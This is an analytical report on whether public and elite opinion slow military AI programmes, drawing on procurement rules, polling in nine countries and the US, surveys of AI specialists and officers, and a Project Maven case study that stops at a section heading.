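# How Far Elite and Public Opinion Constrain Military AI Adoption

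## How opinion could slow a military AI programme, and how to tell

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces build, buy or use. It ranges from office software and repair forecasts to programs that search drone video for targets and weapons that can fire without waiting for a person. Opposition to these weapons dates back to at least 2004. In 2013, campaign groups formally launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots to seek an international ban, and the members of a UN convention on conventional weapons agreed to discuss the subject. Since then, engineers have petitioned their employers and sometimes resigned, and companies have limited what soldiers may do with their products.

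Armed forces have kept buying AI despite opposition. It is hard to say whether they would have bought more, or sooner, without it, partly because programme schedules, unlike protests, are often not public. A petition with thousands of names may have no effect on a delivery date that one supplier's quiet refusal may set back by a year.

### What the term covers

Most of the argument over a military AI system is about whether it takes part in killing and how much it decides without a person. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey in nine countries on six uses of AI that differ in these two ways. In the three uses that kill nobody directly, AI finds enemy supply routes in satellite images, recommends evacuation routes, or flies drones that disrupt enemy communications. In the other three, AI identifies possible targets for air strikes, suggests attack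 options during a battle, or runs a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units with no human intervention.

That last system is a fully autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. Public debate focuses on these weapons, but they are an edge case among military uses of AI, and someone who wants them banned may not object to using AI for satellite analysis. The categories also overlap in practice. Commanders generally have to verify the targets that an algorithm proposes, but Toh and Ayoub (2026), in *The Business of Military AI*, a study for the Brennan Center for Justice in New York, warn that they may become too willing to accept its proposals.

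### From trial contract to budget line

In the United States, a military AI system normally begins as a trial, in which the Pentagon pays one or more companies to build a prototype. It often does this under an "other transaction" agreement, a type of contract exempt from many of the usual purchasing rules. Congress created these agreements as a pilot scheme in 1989, and spending through them rose from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024. A prototype that works can lead to a larger contract for wider use. The programme is established once it becomes a program of record, meaning it has its own line in the long-term budget, the multi-year plan that records the Pentagon's decisions about resources (Congressional Research Service, 2024). Project Maven, the Pentagon's effort to analyse drone footage with AI, began as a pilot in 2017 and went through all these stages.

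Adoption means the move of a system from trial to funded, routine use by armed forces. A program of record is the clearest sign of it, though troops can come to rely on a tool that has no budget line of its own. Opponents can stop a system more easily during a trial, when a company or an official can let a small contract lapse. Once the system has its own budget line, it also has an office and users, and someone senior must defend the decision to end it.

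### What counts as a constraint

A constraint is an effect of opposition on a programme. There are five possible effects, and one episode can produce several of them:

- The programme stops, and the armed forces put nothing in its place.
- The system enters service later than it would have done without the opposition.
- The system becomes dearer, for instance because the remaining suppliers can charge more.
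- The work moves to another supplier. Substitution is the replacement of a supplier that leaves by another that is willing.
- The system goes ahead under different terms, such as a rule that a person must approve each strike.

Replacing one company with another may, on its own, constrain a military AI programme very little. The armed forces lose nothing if the second company starts at once, charges the same and does the job as well.

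Salience is how much an issue matters to people when they vote, buy or choose an employer, not which side they take. A person can tell a pollster that AI weapons are wrong and never act on that view. Opposition with low salience gives governments and companies no reason to change their plans.

### Two expectations

Scholars have long disagreed about whether opinion constrains foreign and defence policy. *Public Opinion and Foreign Policy* (Holsti, 1992) traced the sceptical view to American research after the Second World War. By the mid-1960s, researchers broadly agreed that the public's views on foreign affairs were volatile and unstructured and had little effect on policy. A State Department official told one researcher, "To hell with public opinion", and a classic study found that voters' attitudes on foreign policy influenced members of the House of Representatives less than their attitudes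 on domestic questions did.

A permissive consensus is a public mood in which most people tolerate a policy, or do not think about it, and leaders are free to act. That tolerance may not last. Maxey (2025), in *Public Beliefs about the Role of Military Force*, notes that 90 per cent of Americans approved of military action in Afghanistan when the air strikes began in October 2001. Approval sank over the following years, but the authorisation for the use of force that Congress passed in that climate was still used to justify operations in Syria in 2017. A military AI programme could similarly win funding while the public is not paying attention and keep it after people start to object.

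The rival expectation is that small groups can constrain a programme because it needs their consent or skill. These groups include AI specialists, company leaders, officers, officials and lawmakers, and "elite opinion" means their views. A few hundred such people, well organised, may set limits that millions of mildly disapproving voters cannot. They may also bring a question into mass politics. *Grand theories of European integration in the twenty-first century* (Hooghe and Marks, 2019) describes this happening to the European Union. Governments and interest groups could once settle integration among themselves, but parties and movements carried it into elections and referendums, and the old permissive consensus now "seems broken". In this account, whether an issue enters mass politics depends partly on its stakes but more on whether somebody has the capacity to politicise it. *A Postfunctionalist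 Theory of European Integration* (Hooghe and Marks, 2009) had already argued that politicisation had made the preferences of the general public and of parties decisive.

Hodson and Puetter (2019) object that European integration still intensified after the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, because mainstream governing parties got round the opposition. Their objection carries over to weapons and software. If the public mood matters most, a programme will easily find a way round when somebody refuses. If organised minorities matter more, it will stop, wait or accept conditions. The same poll can fit both expectations, and Jungherr and colleagues, who found what they call a "conditionally permissive consensus" on military AI, did not observe whether policymakers heed it. The answer may differ between countries. Risse-Kappen argues in *Public Opinion, Domestic Structure, and Foreign Policy in Liberal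 Democracies* that the effect of opinion depends less on the issue or the pattern of attitudes than on a country's domestic structure and how its elites build coalitions.

### Six routes, and the ways round them

In political science, a veto player is an actor whose agreement is needed for a change. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, applied the idea to the American dispute over AI weapons and suggested that company managers and the government had thought only the two of them needed to agree, until employees turned out to be a third player. The strength of a veto depends on whether the others can go ahead without the actor who holds it.

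Staff can refuse the work or resign. Belfield attributed their bargaining power to the scarcity of AI specialists. Estimates of the number of specialists in the late 2010s ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000, and newcomers to the field could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. In a small British survey, 16 per cent of people in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 per cent of all technology workers. But managers can give the job to a willing colleague when one employee refuses it. US labour law makes collective refusal hard because bargaining happens company by company, and *The Future of Tech Labor* (2025) adds that a union representing a minority of a workplace cannot negotiate a collective agreement. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, sees some evidence that big AI companies have recently taken on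 more military work with less resistance from their workers.

A company can refuse the military's terms and withhold its product, but the government can then use a rival's. The Pentagon had several suppliers by July 2025, when it hired OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google to develop military uses of their models under contracts worth up to $800 million in total. Replacing a company's product takes longer when other firms have built it into their systems, because those firms must rebuild too.

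Customers who object to a defence contract can make it costly for the company by taking their business elsewhere, but they can't block it. Belfield compares Google, which relies on the public using its services, with Palantir, a data-analysis firm that depends more on large clients and so has less to fear from public sentiment. A government can avoid this pressure by buying from firms like Palantir.

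Lawmakers can withhold money or permission. They have the strongest of the six vetoes, because a programme ends without money and changing suppliers cannot save it. But they need to know what they are voting on, and Toh and Ayoub report that the US military keeps its inventories of AI systems secret. Withholding permission is less effective where the executive makes the rules. For example, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons lets senior officials waive its review, though since 2025 the department has had to report waivers to Congress.

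Officers and soldiers who distrust an AI tool can leave it switched off and keep working as before, so a programme can have funding but no users. Leaders can order units to adopt the tool, but an order is more likely to get it installed than used. One of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's first acts on AI was to direct the Army to put AI-driven command software, by 2027, into the units that coordinate combat.

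Treaties can forbid a weapon altogether, but they bind only the states that join them, so a state that wants the weapon can stay out. The convention in Geneva also works by consensus, so a single government can block a text. Belfield judged in 2020 that researchers' activism had put autonomous weapons firmly on the international agenda but had neither secured a ban nor blocked military research.

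### Estimating a delay

In April 2018, fifty researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, because they feared that its joint centre with the arms maker Hanwha Systems would work on autonomous weapons. KAIST soon said the centre would not. The boycott constrained the centre only if it would otherwise have built such a weapon, and KAIST's promise doesn't show whether it would have.

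Delay is the time between the date on which armed forces would have fielded a system without the opposition and the date on which they did. The actual date is on record, but every claim about delay also relies on an estimate of when they would otherwise have fielded the system. The original schedule is a poor substitute for that estimate, since programmes miss their schedules even without protest.

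There are three ways to estimate the delay. The first is to count the time from when a supplier stops work to when its successor reaches the same point. This usually gives an upper limit, because other parts of the programme, such as training, may continue in the meantime. The second is to take the difference between the programme's timeline and that of a similar country that bought a similar system without the opposition. This gives a rough result, because no two countries match exactly. The third is to ask insiders, who know which step was holding up the rest. But they have reputations to protect, so an official may blame protesters for a delay he caused, a campaigner may claim too much credit, and a company may deny that pressure from its staff influenced it.

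An invented example shows how far apart the figures can be. An air force begins a trial of image-analysis software in January 2020 and plans to have it in routine use by the end of January 2022. The supplier's staff object, and the company stops work at the end of March 2021. A second company takes over and reaches the same point by the end of January 2022. Parliament then passes a budget six months late, and a fault in the cameras delays the project another five months. The software enters routine use at the end of October 2023, 21 months behind plan.

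The opposition accounted for between six and ten months of the 21-month delay, and the budget and the cameras for most of the rest, though a newspaper might well blame the protest for all of it. Replacing the supplier took ten months. A neighbouring air force that also began in January 2020, but met no protest, reached routine use at the end of April 2023, which suggests the opposition added six months. A retired programme manager remembers losing about eight. Had the late budget fallen within the change of supplier, work would have stopped for six of those ten months anyway, and the opposition's share would have been four. That share can even be negative if the new supplier is quicker than the old one.

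All of these methods need a programme to measure, so they miss any that opinion kept from being proposed. If a general never asks for an autonomous weapon because he expects an outcry, there is no schedule to check for delays. Decision-makers may even anticipate opinion without being aware of it, which Holsti listed among the reasons why case studies of foreign policy seldom mention the public. This influence may be large, but it is easy to assert without evidence. Holsti cites an earlier survey of the research, which found that scholars had often claimed that public opinion was a constraint but had rarely demonstrated it.

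### Other reasons programmes slip

Some systems fail for technical reasons. Toh and Ayoub describe a US Navy exercise off California in which drone boats from one company, running another company's autonomy software, were so hard to coordinate that the Navy halted the exercise for safety. A product can also face both technical problems and protest. Microsoft staff protested against the company's headset for the US Army, and a majority of the soldiers who tried it reported at least one physical impairment.

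Money problems and procedure slow even programmes that nobody opposes. The *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, names development delays and inflation among the causes of rising costs in major weapons programmes. It also reports immature technology in programmes on a purchasing track that the Pentagon designed for speed. Lofgren, a specialist in defence budgeting at George Mason University, argues that the program of record hampers the adoption of new technology because it depends on planning years ahead.

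Slow procedure muddles the evidence in a second way. Holsti points out that the longer a decision takes, the more likely Congress, pressure groups and the media are to bring opinion to bear on it. Heavy opposition to a late programme may therefore be a result of the delay rather than its cause.

A government that fears invasion buys faster, and its engineers and voters are likely to object less, so a quick programme in a frightened country is weak evidence about whether opposition would slow one elsewhere. The war in Ukraine has done much to encourage the Pentagon's spending on drones. If a supplier drops out and the programme still speeds up, the war may have hidden a delay that would have been visible in a quieter year.

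## What the public, AI specialists and officers think of military AI

Most people accept most military uses of AI when pollsters describe the uses one at a time. Their objections centre on weapons that kill without a person's approval, in China as much as in the United States or Europe. It is harder to tell whether these views could slow a programme, because the answers change a lot with the wording of the question and many respondents have barely followed the subject.

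### Six uses in nine countries

Jungherr and colleagues made the widest comparison, using an Ipsos survey of 1,000 people in each of nine countries between 28 January and 2 March 2026. Respondents rated the six uses of military AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). They all belonged to online panels, so the results describe internet users. The survey did not include Ukraine, Russia or Israel, whose people have recent experience of war. The table gives the average ratings, with the most favourable country at the top.

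| Country | Satellite images | Evacuation routes | Drones that jam signals | Targets for air strikes | Attack options in battle | Fully autonomous defence system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.50 | 5.47 | 5.52 | 5.41 | 5.40 | 4.98 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.33 | 5.36 | 5.38 | 5.28 | 5.06 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.20 | 5.21 | 5.22 | 5.12 | 4.87 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 5.10 | 5.14 | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.65 |
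| France | 5.39 | 5.08 | 5.06 | 5.03 | 4.93 | 4.42 |
| United States | 5.22 | 5.15 | 4.99 | 4.85 | 4.83 | 4.31 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 5.10 | 4.91 | 4.92 | 4.80 | 4.15 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 5.02 | 4.98 | 4.93 | 4.58 | 4.22 |
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.94 | 4.71 | 4.67 | 4.45 | 3.89 |

The fully autonomous system ranked last in every country. Satellite analysis ranked first in eight countries and fell 0.02 points short of first in China. In every country, ratings dropped most between AI that suggests attacks and AI that carries them out, with drops ranging from about 0.2 points in Taiwan to 0.65 in Germany.

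On the scale from 1 to 7, 53 of the 54 averages in the table are favourable, meaning above the midpoint of 4. The exception is the British average of 3.89 for the autonomous system, which has a sampling margin of about 0.14 either way and is therefore too close to 4 to count as clear opposition. British answers also varied widely, so this nearly neutral average combines many firm supporters with many firm opponents. Jungherr and colleagues mistakenly give the midpoint as 3.5 in one passage, which would make all 54 averages favourable.

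About 12 per cent of the sample rated none of the six uses, mostly because they chose "cannot assess". Among French respondents, 28.5 per cent chose this for all six, compared with 6.6 per cent of Chinese respondents. People who gave no rating were more often women, older or less educated. They also saw less benefit in AI and objected more strongly to machines that kill. The averages leave these people out and so probably make the public look a little more favourable than it is.

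The same respondents strongly agreed with the principle that machines should never decide about life and death without human control, with averages of 6.05 among Americans and 6.13 among the British. Yet the Americans gave 4.31, slightly better than neutral, to a system that destroys enemy units "without human intervention". Quite a few people must have endorsed the principle and then accepted a weapon that breaks it. The description may have made the weapon more acceptable, since it called the weapon a defence system and its victims "units". Jungherr and colleagues expect that an offensive weapon would have met firmer resistance.

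### What goes with support

Jungherr and colleagues averaged each person's six ratings into one measure of support. They used a regression, a statistical model, to estimate how much support differs with each attitude when the others stay the same. Several of the predictions they had registered in advance failed.

Belief in AI's broader benefits was the strongest predictor of support for military AI. Ipsos had asked whether AI would help the economy grow, help governments plan, help parties talk to voters and help humanity face existential threats. Each extra point on that seven-point scale went with 0.45 points more support. Hawkishness, meaning readiness to accept military force, came second at 0.17. Confidence in international rules and a belief that AI is dangerous each went with slightly more support (0.10), although the researchers had predicted that confidence in international rules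 would go with less. Trust in the major powers (−0.02) and a principled objection to machines that kill (−0.01, indistinguishable from zero) made almost no difference.

Principled objection mattered more for the fully autonomous weapon. With attitudes put on a common scale, a typical difference in principled objection went with a rating 0.17 points lower for that weapon, compared with 0.02 points lower for the six uses together. People who object to killer robots generally don't extend the objection to satellite analysis. Even for the autonomous weapon, a typical difference in how useful people found AI mattered about four times as much.

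Jungherr and colleagues offer two possible explanations for why people who fear AI want armies to have it. These people may think their own country cannot leave a dangerous technology to its enemies, or they may simply regard AI as important, for good and ill. Jungherr and colleagues could not test either explanation because they surveyed each person only once, which also means that their coefficients show correlation but not causation.

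If a good opinion of AI does cause support for its military uses, worsening public opinion of AI could weaken that support even without a campaign against a weapon. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the share of US adults who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 per cent in April 2025 to 55 per cent in March 2026. The share was 53 per cent in September, according to the pollster's second *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Quinnipiac linked AI to war only in the March poll, so these figures don't show whether views of military AI also changed.

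### Chinese and Western respondents

Nationality explains only about 5 per cent of the variation in support, and the rest lies between people in the same country. On the seven-point scale, a country's average is typically 0.28 points from the average of all nine countries, while an individual is typically 1.25 points from their own country's average.

China is still the most favourable country, averaging 5.39 overall against 4.88 in the United States and 4.61 in Britain. But Taiwan, a democracy that China threatens, is close behind at 5.30, and the Taiwanese rated the fully autonomous weapon higher than the Chinese did. The form of government therefore doesn't explain the ranking well, and attitudes to AI explain it better. The Chinese rated AI's benefits at 5.24 on average and the Taiwanese at 5.00, compared with 4.55 for Americans and 4.11 for Finns. The Chinese were also the most hawkish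 and the least worried about AI's risks. Once Jungherr and colleagues allowed for differences of this kind, the variation between countries shrank by 48 per cent.

Fear of a neighbour does not explain the ranking either. Finland, which has a long border with Russia, came second from bottom, well below Spain. Within Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, though, people who trusted Russia less supported military AI slightly more. A threat may raise support among those who feel it most while the country as a whole remains more sceptical than a safer one. This qualifies the idea that voters in frightened countries will raise few objections.

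The Chinese figures need particular care because people in China who dislike their army's plans may not tell a pollster, and Jungherr and colleagues report no test for such caution. Chinese answers also varied less than American ones. Statistical checks suggest that people in different countries may use the rating scale somewhat differently, so the researchers treat comparisons between national averages as approximate. Even so, Chinese respondents' average agreement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions alone was 5.49. Western campaigners appeal to this reservation, and it exists in China too, though more weakly.

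### Rivals, middle options and other effects of wording

Most other polls on the subject are American, and a group with a stake in the debate paid for several of them. Gallup interviewed 3,128 adults between 25 April and 5 May 2025, as reported in Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). Its partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen the United States in its technological competition with China. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 48 per cent of respondents opposed developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 39 per cent supported it. When Gallup asked them to suppose that other countries developed such weapons first, 53 per cent were in favour and 32 per cent against. Opposition fell by 16 points, although Gallup had told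 them nothing new about the weapons.

The political scientist Michael Horowitz had found this effect a decade earlier. *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016) describes two experiments in which he randomly assigned Americans to different versions of a question about autonomous weapons. Support rose markedly when the question mentioned that other countries or armed groups were developing the weapons. It also rose when the weapons would protect American troops. Horowitz was responding to some campaigners' argument that public opposition made autonomous weapons unlawful under the Martens Clause, an old provision of the law of war that appeals to "the public conscience". His experiments suggested that this opposition depended too much on circumstances to support the argument.

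Some opposition is firmer than the rest. In later work that Jungherr and colleagues cite, Horowitz and Maxey distinguished people who object on moral grounds from people who object because they expect the weapons to work badly. The second group can more easily come to accept the weapons if a rival has them or if they improve. The 32 per cent who stayed opposed in Gallup's scenario roughly indicate the size of the first group, though some of them may have had practical reasons.

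Most Americans also do not rate competition with China as a high priority when a poll asks about it alongside other aims. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported for the Associated Press that in October 2026 about eight in ten Americans called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same of competing with China. Mentioning a rival shifts opinion most when the question ties the rival to a particular weapon.

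Offering a middle option also changes the result. On 25 February 2026 Morning Consult polled 1,976 adults for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington technology think tank, which published the results in *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). Respondents could choose to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons (21 per cent), to research them without deploying them (49 per cent) or to do no research at all (13 per cent). In the same poll 71 per cent agreed that the country should "research and develop" such weapons to understand them and to defend itself. Supporters of the weapons can therefore cite the 71 per cent, while opponents can cite the 62 per cent who chose either research without deployment or no research.

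Morning Consult asked about human control again between 6 and 8 March, this time for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants safeguards on AI. In the group's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 75 per cent of 2,200 adults agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve meaningful human judgement, and 11 per cent disagreed. Asked next whether AI weapons should ever be allowed to decide on their own to take a life, 29 per cent agreed and 57 per cent disagreed. Both majorities favoured human control, but the minority willing to leave the decision to a machine was much larger on the second question. At least 4 per cent of the sample must have agreed with both statements. The second question may have confused people, because it began "Do you believe" and offered answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Rocco (2026), in the group's press release, *Three-Quarters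 of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons*, reported the 75 per cent but not the 29.

Support may also depend on whether the question describes AI as identifying targets or selecting them. Quinnipiac University interviewed 1,397 adults by telephone between 19 and 23 March, and they opposed the military "using AI to select military targets" by 51 per cent to 36. In the nine-country Ipsos survey, Americans had averaged 4.85, clearly on the favourable side, for AI that helps "identify potential targets". The wording may explain some of the gap, since "identify" leaves the choice to an officer and "select" sounds as if it does not. But Ipsos also used an online rating scale, and Quinnipiac called after the press had linked AI to the choice of targets in American air strikes on Iran, with reports of civilian deaths. Quinnipiac's respondents split 45 to 44 on surveillance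 for security purposes, which kills nobody directly.

Both March polls took place during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the AI company that refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans. In a YouGov poll for *The Economist*, conducted between 6 and 9 March during the same dispute, 44 per cent said companies should be able to restrict how the military uses their AI, and 25 per cent said the military should be free to use the tools as it wanted. ITIF named the two disputed uses in its question, and 53 per cent sided with the companies, while 29 per cent favoured full military access. Americans for Responsible Innovation offered more choices for how the government should respond to a company that refused those uses: 41 per cent chose negotiating limits, 12 per cent compelling the company, and 16 per cent banning it from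 doing business in the country, while 31 per cent were unsure.

The two polls differed most among Republicans. In ITIF's poll, 43 per cent of Republicans would let companies set limits, compared with 24 per cent in YouGov's less than two weeks later. Between the polls, the Pentagon went from threatening Anthropic to barring its products, and Republicans may have followed their administration. YouGov's vaguer wording could also explain the drop. People who expected AI to harm society favoured the companies by 52 per cent to 18, while those who expected it to help were split. This fits the link between general views of AI and views of military AI found in all nine countries.

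The table sets the American questions about weapons and targets side by side.

| Poll | Dates | What respondents judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | April–May 2025 | Developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons | 39% for, 48% against |
| Vigers and Lall | April–May 2025 | The same, if other countries develop them first | 53% for, 32% against |
| ITIF | 25 February 2026 | Deploying AI-controlled weapons, only researching them, or neither | 21%, 49%, 13% |
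| ITIF | 25 February 2026 | A human should always make the final decision to use lethal force | 79% agree |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | 6–8 March 2026 | Lethal decisions should involve meaningful human judgement | 75% agree, 11% disagree |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | 6–8 March 2026 | AI weapons may ever decide alone to take a life | 29% agree, 57% disagree |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 19–23 March 2026 | The military using AI to select targets | 36% for, 51% against |

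Across all these question wordings, a large majority wants a person to make the final decision to kill. In ITIF's poll, 81 per cent of both Democrats and Republicans gave that answer. It is also the easiest demand for a government to meet. A ministry can require an officer to approve each strike and still buy software that finds the targets, drafts the attack plans and reads the satellite images. In terms of the five kinds of constraint, public opinion of this sort would change a programme's terms far more readily than it would stop the programme.

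### Whether anyone acts on it

Few Americans had followed the dispute between the government and Anthropic. In ITIF's poll, 12 per cent had heard "a lot" about it, and 56 per cent had heard "not much" or "nothing at all". Among those who knew of it, half thought that punishing Anthropic was government overreach and 35 per cent thought it necessary for national security. But 30 per cent of respondents had no opinion on the supply chain risk designation that the government used, which is an official finding that a supplier's product endangers national security.

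Strong poll answers can hide this lack of interest. More than half of ITIF's respondents were "very concerned" about AI weapons that fire without human involvement. But the poll asked about six worries, including misinformation, online tracking and other nations' military AI, and between 53 and 56 per cent were "very concerned" about each one. Respondents seem to have been expressing a general unease about AI rather than a particular concern about autonomous weapons.

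Voters can punish a government for a weapon only if the parties differ over it and the voters care. A month before the congressional elections of November 2026, few Americans thought that either party had an advantage in handling AI, as Ortutay and Sanders reported. The AI issue that had become prominent in major races was data centres, which directly affect the people who live near them. In March, 65 per cent of adults opposed an AI data centre in their own community, and most of them cited electricity costs or water use. The Reagan Institute's *2026 Reagan National Defense Survey* (2026), which began interviewing just after the vote, found that the wars that figured in the campaigns were those involving Iran and Israel. AI had a part in the Iran strikes, so some voters may have had it in mind, but they would have been judging the war rather than the software.

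The parties do divide sharply over the defence budget. YouGov (2026) found that in July 2026, 55 per cent of adult citizens opposed raising defence spending from $891 billion to $1.14 trillion, and 30 per cent favoured it. Support was 65 per cent among Republicans and 11 per cent among Democrats. If Congress cut the budget, it would slow AI programmes along with everything else, even if nobody had voted against AI.

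The polls from February and March also don't show whether any respondent cancelled a subscription, switched product or left a job over military AI. Support for a company that refuses the Pentagon is weak as a market force, because many people distrust AI companies. Two-thirds of ITIF's sample thought that technology companies have a responsibility to limit how their products are used, but only 14 per cent trusted AI companies most with decisions about AI. The same share chose the military, while 22 per cent chose an independent scientific or ethics board, the most common answer. By September, 74 per cent of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, according to a Quinnipiac University poll. People may therefore approve of a refusal without feeling any loyalty to the company that made it.

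Age differences in opinion could matter later. In Quinnipiac's March poll, adults under about 30 opposed using AI to select targets by 69 per cent to 24, while people over 80, the oldest group, favoured it by 47 to 32. Ignorance of the technology probably does not explain this, because younger adults rated their own knowledge of AI higher than older adults did. They were also more willing to trust AI with ethical decisions in YouGov's July poll, although only 22 per cent of those under 30 did so. The nine-country survey found a weaker age difference in the same direction. With other attitudes equal, a 40-year age gap was associated with about a third of a point more support among the older. Armies and AI companies recruit young people, so if people keep these views as they age, the views will affect those employers before they affect elections.

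### What AI specialists will work on

AI specialists, whose labour these programmes need, distinguish between military uses of AI in much the same way as the public, but more sharply. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 researchers who had published at the leading machine learning conferences. They overwhelmingly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but were less opposed to other military work and least opposed to logistics software.

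The AI researchers had little trust in national militaries to shape AI in the public interest, but a good deal of trust in scientific and international organisations. Americans in general took a different view in a 2018 survey by Zhang and Dafoe. About half had at least a fair amount of confidence in the US military to develop AI, which put it level with university researchers at the top of the list. ITIF's 2026 poll used a different question, so its 14 per cent figure does not prove that the military has lost this standing.

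People in industry sounded more willing than the academics. Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020), at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, surveyed 160 AI professionals at American companies two years after Google staff protested against Project Maven. About 38 per cent felt positive about working on Pentagon-funded projects, 39 per cent were neutral and 24 per cent were negative. *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence* (Ryseff, Landree and colleagues, 2022), a RAND Corporation study, found that about a third of the engineers surveyed at three large Silicon Valley companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI. The researchers saw no unbridgeable gap between the industry and the Pentagon.

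A quarter or a third of a workforce is a large minority, and its views are far more intense than those of the same share of voters. Managers can still give the work to willing or indifferent employees, unless the objectors have rare skills or are numerous enough to embarrass the company in public. Survey averages don't show who the objectors are. The surveys also measure opinions and stated intentions, and all of them predate both the spread of chatbots and most of the war in Ukraine. Reis observes that large AI companies have since met less resistance from their workers, which suggests that refusals have become rarer or that people who would refuse have gone elsewhere.

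### What officers and officials trust

Officers judge military AI as users. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, surveyed students at the Army and Naval War Colleges, which train senior officers, and published the results in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2023. The students' support for AI and their trust in it varied with the level of the decision and the kind of human oversight. These concerns are more practical than the moral ones campaigners raise, and officers who have them may not use a tool even after it is funded.

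The newest evidence on officials comes from *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 American national security practitioners for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. A majority put the risk of a catastrophe from advanced AI at or above the level they found acceptable. Respondents would not make general-purpose, highly autonomous systems a priority, and they leaned towards caution over speed. They agreed that the government lacks an independent capacity to test AI systems, but disagreed about whether people would notice a loss of control over an AI system before it mattered.

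The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, supported the survey, and the respondents were not a random sample of officials. "Advanced AI" also covers much more than the software that armies buy today. Still, the respondents were no more relaxed than the public, though they might have been expected to be. Their worries were also more specific. While 75 per cent of voters told ITIF that AI is not yet reliable enough for life-or-death decisions without oversight, the practitioners could name the missing institution that would determine whether it is.

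Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, wrote the foreword with Philip Reiner, the think tank's chief executive. They concluded that the practitioners had largely reached the right verdict, but that this had been "insufficient to galvanize progress" in the institutions that have to act. This weakens the hope that elite opinion will constrain military AI, because the practitioners have access that campaigners lack, and their caution has not yet given the government the testing capacity they think it needs. An official worried about AI may also fear falling behind China, have a deadline, or answer to a less worried superior, and a survey of attitudes does not measure these pressures.

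Governments can also influence public opinion. If Republicans turned against company limits because their administration did, then a poll taken during a dispute partly measures how well each side has persuaded its own supporters. The same is true of the rival's weapon in Gallup's question, because officials choose how often to mention Chinese drones and can thereby shift the opinion that is supposed to constrain them.

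## Google's exit from Project Maven and what became of the programme

In 2018 thousands of Google employees pressed the company to leave Project Maven, the Pentagon's first major attempt to bring commercial AI into military intelligence, and Google agreed. The Pentagon lost a supplier it had badly wanted, but other firms had taken over most of Google's work within about a year, and the protest probably delayed Maven by a few months. American forces used Maven's software to find targets in the 2026 war with Iran.

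### What Maven was and what Google supplied

Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, founded Maven on 26 April 2017 with a memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. According to Breaking Defense's *Google Helps Chinese Military, Why Not US?* (2018), one type of airborne sensor occupied 21 analysts full-time, who got through about 15 per cent of its footage. Work told a small team to field software that would detect and classify objects in drone video, at first for the campaign against Islamic State. The team had to fit the software into existing programmes in 90-day sprints and then move on to other kinds of intelligence.

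Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven day to day, described the plan at a conference a few months later. He wanted algorithms in a war zone by the end of 2017, focused first on 38 classes of object, and he hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. The Pentagon had given his team about 36 months to explore how best to work with industry because, he said, "you don't buy AI like you buy ammunition". According to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*, he also said that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon".

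Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson interviewed more than 200 insiders and opponents for her book *Project Maven* (2026), which describes what followed. In an excerpt, *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, she writes that Cukor and his backers intended from the outset to use AI to help target people and objects. The Google employees who suspected this in 2018 were right, although officials publicly denied it.

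Cukor thought Google had the best AI team in the world. He contacted its DeepMind laboratory and got no reply, then failed to interest Google Brain, another of its research groups. He ended up with Google Cloud, which was looking for customers. Manson told Justin Hendrix in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026) that Google Cloud was to write the algorithms that label objects in drone video and build a display, a kind of "Google Earth for war", that would put those objects on a map. An operator could then click on a white dot, take its coordinates and aim at it.

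Google signed an 18-month contract in September 2017. It worked through ECS Federal, a contractor in Virginia, on terms that ruled out a press release unless both sides agreed. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) reported that the whole deal was worth $25 million to $30 million, of which Google would get $15 million. A member of Google's defence sales team told colleagues to expect a budget of $250 million a year as the programme grew. The Intercept took this as Google's future revenue, but the email describes spending on the programme, which had other suppliers too, so Google's share may have been much smaller.

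Google's sales team thought Maven could lead to a larger contract. The Pentagon was about to buy cloud computing under a contract worth $10 billion over ten years, and the Pentagon was already speeding up the security certification of Google's cloud. But Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, told staff in 2018 that the Maven contract was "only" for $9 million.

### The letter, the resignations and the supposed walkout

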